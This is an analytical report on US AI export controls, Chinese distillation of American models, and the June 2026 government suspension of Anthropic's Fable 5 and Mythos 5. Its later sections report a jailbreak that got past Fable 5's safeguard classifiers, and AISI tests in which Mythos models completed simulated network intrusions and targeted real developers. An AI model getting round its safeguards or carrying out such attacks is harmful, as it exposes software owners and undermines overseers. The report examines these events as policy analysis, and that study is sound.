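Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. The European Commission objected that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. The bureau's two stated criteria for the top group were measures to prevent diversion and an economy whose companies would use AI to advance shared security interests. But the bureau did not assess individual countries in its explanation, so Poland could not tell from it why it was left out when Spain was included.

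On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The press release did not repeal the rule, and 4E091 remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much legal risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release was a rule.

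Throughout this period, suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips would be used elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance on May 31, explaining that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, only on November 19, 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), identifies two surviving parts: a licence exception for companies that make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

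### The control on rented computing power

Under the older controls, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them in a third country such as Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 Bureau of Industry and Security opinion that export rules did not cover cloud computing. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

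The new rule narrows the gap by controlling the chips in the data centre. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places count too. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP:

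12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A Malaysian data centre that has 5,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, for example, would exceed the threshold and need a licence, even if it originally bought the chips for other customers. If it was already renting them to the company when the rule took effect, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If it rents out only 700, it stays below the threshold. But the bureau adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so two linked sites that each rent out 400 would exceed it.

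The threshold is very low compared with what frontier developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1,600 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, but they have enough memory to hold 21 copies of Kimi K3. The bureau says it is targeting the training of advanced models, but a threshold this low also restricts Chinese companies that want to run or adapt existing models. It also makes evasion harder, because a company that wanted to train a large model would have to split the work among many unconnected data centres.

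The rule has gaps. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because the bureau thinks they pose less of a threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so enforcing that limit depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running. The control also covers only overseas data centres, so it apparently doesn't apply if a Chinese company rents the same chips in the United States.

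The US has meanwhile loosened its policy on selling chips to China itself. A rule published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) lets officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case if the applicant meets certain conditions. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and more memory. Sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, which is hard to explain if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese developers.

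### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. This concern has some basis. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The government may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

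Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they send monthly reports to the bureau. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor has to apply for one. The exemption can be defended on security grounds because US authorities can inspect and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in a growing market, whether or not the government intended it.

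The Brazilian buyer of 20,000 H100s still needs a licence but no longer faces a national limit. A Polish buyer, which would have faced the same limit in 2025, now needs no licence unless it serves customers from China or the other embargoed countries above the threshold.

The Commerce Department attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that the bureau had always written its own rules before. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

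### Chips are on the list and model weights are not

As of December 2026, the Commerce Control List covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the high-bandwidth memory they use. The new control on data centres extends these restrictions to some rented computing power. Since the removal of 4E091, the list has had no classification specific to model weights. An American developer can place its best model in a Brazilian-owned data centre without the licence that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required, although embargoes and restrictions on particular buyers and uses still apply.

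The government therefore controls chips, which are harder to smuggle than model weights. An H100 has to travel through a port, whereas a thief can copy weights in minutes or hours. Removing 4E091 may make little practical difference to theft, because developers already guard their weights as their most valuable property and thieves would ignore a licence requirement. 4E091 would mainly have affected where developers chose to store their models. The government can still restrict particular models without a general rule, as it did in June 2026 with a directive to Anthropic alone.

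## Distillation as a reason to restrict access

In distillation, a developer queries another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. Export controls on chips do not stop a Chinese developer from doing this with an American model, since it needs only hosted access to that model. American companies and officials increasingly cite distillation as a reason to deny Chinese users access to frontier models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

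### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) prompts in an area where it wants its own model (the student) to improve, such as programming. It saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce similar text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

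In the original technique, from 2015, the student trains on the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next word. Suppose the teacher gives "falls" a probability of 0.7, "drops" 0.2 and "sinks" 0.1. Training adjusts the student to minimise

loss = −(0.7 × ln q₁ + 0.2 × ln q₂ + 0.1 × ln q₃)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the student's own probabilities for the three words. The loss is lowest when they match the teacher's. But a hosted model normally returns only text. An outsider gets one word, say "falls", and can only minimise −ln q₁, so it takes many answers to learn that "drops" would also have done. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data.

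Developers can also use the teacher to write out step-by-step reasoning, clean training data and grade the student's attempts at hard problems, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that work.

The student model never receives the teacher's weights, and how much it gains depends partly on its size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek's R1 and for smaller Qwen models that learned from it on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

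| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but is 22 points behind on GPQA, so a single test can be a misleading measure of how much ability transferred. R1's full reasoning was also available for training these students, an advantage that a rival using a hosted model usually lacks. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning to make distillation harder, though CNAS reports that people sometimes get the models to reveal it.

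Two other experiments suggest caution about measured gains from distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers on test questions and then distilled them using unrelated material. Every student's GPQA score rose, even when the student had trained only on number sequences. A high score may therefore partly reflect the teacher's earlier training on the test. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) measures how close students' answers are in meaning to their teachers', where 1 is identical. Distillation raised a Qwen student from 0.788 to 0.862 and a Llama student from 0.814 to 0.874. These gains are modest and start from a high baseline, and an answer can be wrong even if it resembles the teacher's.

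### The accusations of 2026

In a memo sent to the US House committee on competition with China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" (Taipei Times, 2026). The News quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

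Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the alleged campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and used almost 25,000 accounts.

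An exchange can be one line or many pages, so the number of tokens is more informative than the number of exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. The last column applies this per-exchange range to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Implied tokens |
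|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 122 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so MiniMax and Alibaba would have had far more than they needed to do something similar. DeepSeek's total was slightly below 4 billion. A third of the tokens would be 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used at one stage of R1's training, not "orders of magnitude" more, as CNAS argues. DeepSeek's share was closer to 1 per cent than to a third, and its documented use of Claude is the smallest of the accused companies, although it is the most famous of them. These figures include only what Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

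The US government adopted the companies' complaint in stages. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation, mainly from China. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) in a joint advisory. CyberInsider reports that the agencies described millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

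### How the companies identified the users, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic says it identified each of the first three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

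The evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it without Anthropic's logs. The agencies' advisory is a second judgement, but probably not a fully independent one, because the companies that run the models hold most of the records. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion. It supports export controls on chips, and argues that people who do not know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed.

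The text that Chinese models produce offers an independent check on claims of distillation. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models try to identify who or what wrote a text. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 correctly names the developer for most texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, but it names Claude as the author of nearly every text from the newer Kimi K3 and from Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026. Anthropic has separately accused Zhipu of a 17-day campaign against Claude in June and July.

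Other results fit the accusations less well. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through 3.7, yet Fable 5.2 attributes most texts from the three releases before Qwen3.8 to Alibaba. It also attributes most texts from Grok 4.7, an American model, to GPT. A developer's model can pick up another model's style from web pages that the other model wrote, or from the output of a third model trained on it. Similar style can support an accusation that rests on other evidence, but it can't establish who sent the requests or how much they improved the new model.

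Chinese publications are better evidence that the practice exists. In the papers that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan describe training smaller models on material from OpenAI's models. These papers do not confirm the fraudulent accounts or the volumes that Anthropic reports.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports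 that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears.

Chinese officials had made a similar argument in private. Reuters reported that US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment.

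The Chinese officials are right about the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of service, which a customer can break without committing a crime. American companies do use Chinese models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open-weight models.

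But downloading a model that its developer has published is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names to use one that its developer has withheld. The ministry did not address the accounts in its reply. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials could break US laws on wire fraud and computer access, even if the training that follows is lawful. The American complaint is therefore much stronger about how the companies obtained the answers than about their use in training.

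### The main reason for China's progress, or one of several

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously.

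Nobody has directly measured how much distillation improves Chinese models. CNAS explains that an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without answers from American models, which would require private data and hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead reasons that competitive companies would not keep paying for distillation if it did not work. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it does not show that distillation is the main cause of the models' performance.

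MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs "several-fold". It bases this partly on Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on the effect of distillation.

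Suppose the true saving is fourfold. A company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would then be in the position of one with four tenths, and would still have to make up a factor of 2.5 in other ways:

10 ÷ 4 = 2.5

Because the savings multiply, logarithms give the share of the gap that distillation closes. A fourfold saving would close 60 per cent of a tenfold gap (log 4 ÷ log 10 = 0.60), and a twofold saving would close 30 per cent. If the saving is fourfold, the US official and the people who disputed the official's view could both be right, since distillation would be the largest factor but Chinese developers would still need several others. Epoch AI's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish between the two cases.

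Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the effect of distillation is shrinking. He says it helps most when a model first enters a new field, such as advanced physics, by giving it good examples to imitate. The long reinforcement learning process that follows now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models are becoming good enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. He thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to influence Kimi K3.

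The White House itself made a more modest claim than the official who spoke to Reuters. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that distillation produces similar, cheaper models that lack the full capabilities of the originals. The evidence suggests that distillation has substantially helped Chinese developers, especially with skills such as programming, but it is not strong enough to say confidently that distillation is the main reason they have caught up.

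### Excluding a country compared with narrower measures

Even a substantial effect would justify excluding a whole country only if the exclusion worked and narrower measures did not. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, so governments and criminals could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* gives this some indirect support, reporting that hidden triggers that made a teacher model refuse requests passed only weakly to student models trained on its text. But a Chinese developer can add safeguards to a distilled model or leave them out of one it built alone. The danger comes from a capable model without safeguards, and distillation matters mainly because it could help developers build such a model sooner.

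Anthropic was already refusing to serve China during every distillation campaign it has reported. Its ownership rule was more than seven months old when the Alibaba campaign began. These restrictions might have reduced distillation, but they did not prevent tens of millions of exchanges.

The restrictions may also have helped create the market that made the distillation campaigns possible. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) describes a network of resellers who sell Chinese students, professors and programmers access to American models at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model developers. Ordinary customers therefore pay for the network and supply some of the training data, and their requests make the distillers' requests harder to spot. If Anthropic served these people directly,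 some would leave the resellers, but many would stay for the discounts. Supporters of exclusion can reply that a Chinese AI company could then pose as an ordinary local customer, and Anthropic would have to detect distillation before it could close the account.

Identity checks are a narrower option. Uren reports that intermediaries get around them with forged documents, or by recruiting people in low-income countries to complete them in person. The checks are therefore unreliable, but they still burden a distiller more than an ordinary user, because a distiller has to pass them for thousands of accounts instead of one.

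Limits on the number of requests work badly when they apply to each account separately. The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

Many programmers use Claude more than that. The figure is an average, and accounts that Anthropic closed early must have been busier while they were open. Even so, a limit low enough to stop the campaign would probably have hurt many paying customers. Providers do better by looking for similar requests across many accounts, which is how Anthropic says it recognises distillation.

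Companies need to share what they see because a distiller can spread its requests among several providers and cloud companies. CNAS reports that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to show their conversations to model developers, and that uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows sharing between firms. It recommends official guidance on what firms may share and a common database of suspicious patterns that leaves out the conversations themselves. According to MeriTalk, the September advisory also calls for more sharing and suggests that developers subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Any customer wrongly suspected would also receive the altered answers.

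None of these measures depends on a user's nationality, so they would apply equally to an American company that distilled Claude without permission. CNAS finds that many of the resellers' servers are in Hong Kong and Singapore. Anthropic still serves Singapore, so it evidently thinks it can deal with intermediaries there without excluding everyone else.

Penalties against named companies would be more direct. Anthropic pointed out in its June letter that Alibaba operates in the United States and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Uren thinks penalties are more promising than trying to shut down the resellers, because the named companies have something to lose. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. CNAS proposes an emergency order that would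 first freeze the assets of the intermediaries and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers involved. If the developers continued, the government would freeze their assets too.

Such penalties also have limits. A company under sanctions could buy conversation records from a reseller, and other Chinese developers can distil any model it publishes. The existing trade blacklist may not even stop an American provider from answering a listed company's requests, because the Commerce Department does not treat access to a hosted model as a controlled item. These gaps are the best argument for a broader rule.

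So far, however, the US government has held back the narrower measures more for diplomatic reasons than because of evidence that they fail. By June a government committee had judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off blacklisting it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

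## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, while it was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek, the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. Officials and Anthropic have given conflicting accounts of what prompted the controls.

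### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic announced a predecessor, Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. It gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

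Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flagged a request, such as one about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 so that its partners could use it for defensive security work.

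| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public, in countries Anthropic serves | Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| From July 1 | The public, in countries Anthropic serves | Selected US organisations at first |

### From the launch to the shutdown

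Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of June 11, two days after Fable 5 became public. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from sources on both sides. At least five other companies contacted officials, who spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. in Washington the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

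Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to have a licence to export either model to any destination or release it to any "foreign person", with criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The requirement therefore applied to a Canadian customer in Toronto, a Canadian student in Boston and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

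Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The identity checks it had begun in April covered only some users. Americans therefore lost access to models that the order still allowed them to use. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

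Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, so the order mainly affected people in countries it did serve and foreigners living in the United States. The government might still have had a security reason to block them, since Chinese users had repeatedly reached Claude through intermediaries in other countries. An official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which the official thought could happen within weeks.

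### Two accounts of what Amazon found

Lutnick gave only a general reason in his letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Six days after the order, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had still provided no official explanation.

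David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case on June 13. He described it as what he believed after conversations inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand. The table compares his account, taken from Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), with Anthropic's, taken from its statement and its source at Axios.

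| Question | David Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tester find? | A way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities | A narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws |
| How dangerous was it? | Serious, because it could let people operate a cyberweapon | No more dangerous than what GPT-5.5 and other public models can do |
| What did Anthropic do? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | It told officials that the finding did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems |
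| What should have happened? | Anthropic should fix the bypass, after which the controls can end | A narrow bypass should not cause the recall of a widely used product |

Neither side disputes that officials wanted the model taken down or that Anthropic left it online until the letter came. They disagree about when Amodei became involved and what he knew. Sacks says Amodei refused before the government decided to impose controls, but the Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei and other executives spoke to officials after the government had said it would impose them. If the company had only 90 minutes and no details, declining to act looks more like a request for evidence than a refusal to fix a known danger. Sacks's description is fairer if officials had already spent hours explaining the problem, as their account suggests.

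A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's reaction to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). But President Trump said on June 19 that the company had "behaved very responsibly" and responded very quickly, according to *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Trump was discussing Anthropic's conduct after the order, so his praise does not settle what happened before it.

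### What outside experts and later tests established

Amazon declined to discuss its contacts with the government, but Anthropic's later account confirms that Amazon researchers wrote the report. Anthropic had sent the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She concluded that the researchers had obtained help with ordinary defensive work, which should never have triggered an export control. Her opinion is informed, but Anthropic chose her to review the report.

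Other security professionals supported her in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories on June 14, including executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and the total soon passed 100. The signatories argued that the models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, because GPT-5.5, older Claude models and China's Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the ability that had alarmed officials. The letter is good evidence of what other models can do, but weaker evidence of what Amazon found because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

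Stamos also tried to identify what had worried the White House. He told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", code that shows how an attacker could use a flaw. Defenders need such code to test their systems, and attackers can build on it. Only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported the company's own comparison, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon's researchers. The company also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company had not mentioned on June 12. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's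 testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

If these results are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. The same technique might still have revealed more on harder tasks, which is probably the best argument for the government's caution. Anthropic replies that getting past its safeguards in one area does not get an attacker past the rest. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and says the Amazon technique only got answers to requests within this "safety margin". By June 30 no one had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Anthropic had disclosed at launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

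### Why hacking ability worried officials

The concern about Mythos itself had a firm basis. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimates how quickly this length doubles. If it doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

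2^(12/d)

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the doubling time, d, was 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend, although the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more to measure them with.

In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview finished every step in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's other simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so a real target would be harder to attack. Even so, an intelligence service with such a model could attempt many more intrusions without hiring more skilled people.

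iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a different concern from a later test, in which Mythos 5 targeted real software developers and one of them rejected its malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, and its test conditions differed from commercial use.

These results concern models without Fable 5's safeguards. They explain why a government would care if those safeguards failed, but not why it would treat this failure as an emergency. They also don't show that Mythos is clearly more capable than other models, although an official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, a difference that could easily be chance.

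Anthropic had encouraged officials to take the danger seriously. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and on June 10 Amodei called for mandatory independent testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Sacks thought it inconsistent for the company to warn about a cyberweapon and then dismiss a bypass as minor. The two positions are consistent if the bypass did not unlock the dangerous abilities. Anthropic also said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts.

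### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in conflict with another part of the government, the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks broke down, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which put it on a national-security blacklist. Anthropic sued. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Two days after the export order, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

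Some critics suspected retaliation. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the order, noting that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Kahn (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who claimed that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have helped bring on the controls, because officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". If that is true, politics affected at least the tone of the dispute and perhaps the decision.

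Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The warning came from outside the government, from a company that had invested billions in Anthropic and so had a financial reason not to damage it. Two weeks later, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. These facts make it unlikely that officials invented the concern to punish Anthropic, but hostility may still have made them less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with another developer.

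### The exemptions of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington on June 15, and daily talks followed. Insurance Journal names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a central figure in the negotiations. Wingrove and Metz report that Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, while Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials.

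On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Trusted partners are organisations that the US government allows to use a restricted model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list of partners contained more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. According to The State of AI, Lutnick could change the list at any time or bring back the licence requirement.

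The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while ordinary American customers could not use Fable 5. Releasing Mythos 5 first can be defended on security grounds, because a government can check a hundred institutions but not millions of members of the public. Letting foreign employees use Mythos 5 also shows that officials did not consider foreign nationality dangerous in itself once they trusted the employer.

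Insurance Journal links the original order to growing concern in Washington that insiders might steal a model's weights, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Two weeks later the department exempted all of them, so theft by foreign staff was probably not its main concern.

### The return of Fable 5 and its new safeguards

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic initially restored Mythos 5 only to selected US organisations while it worked with the government to extend access to other domestic and foreign partners.

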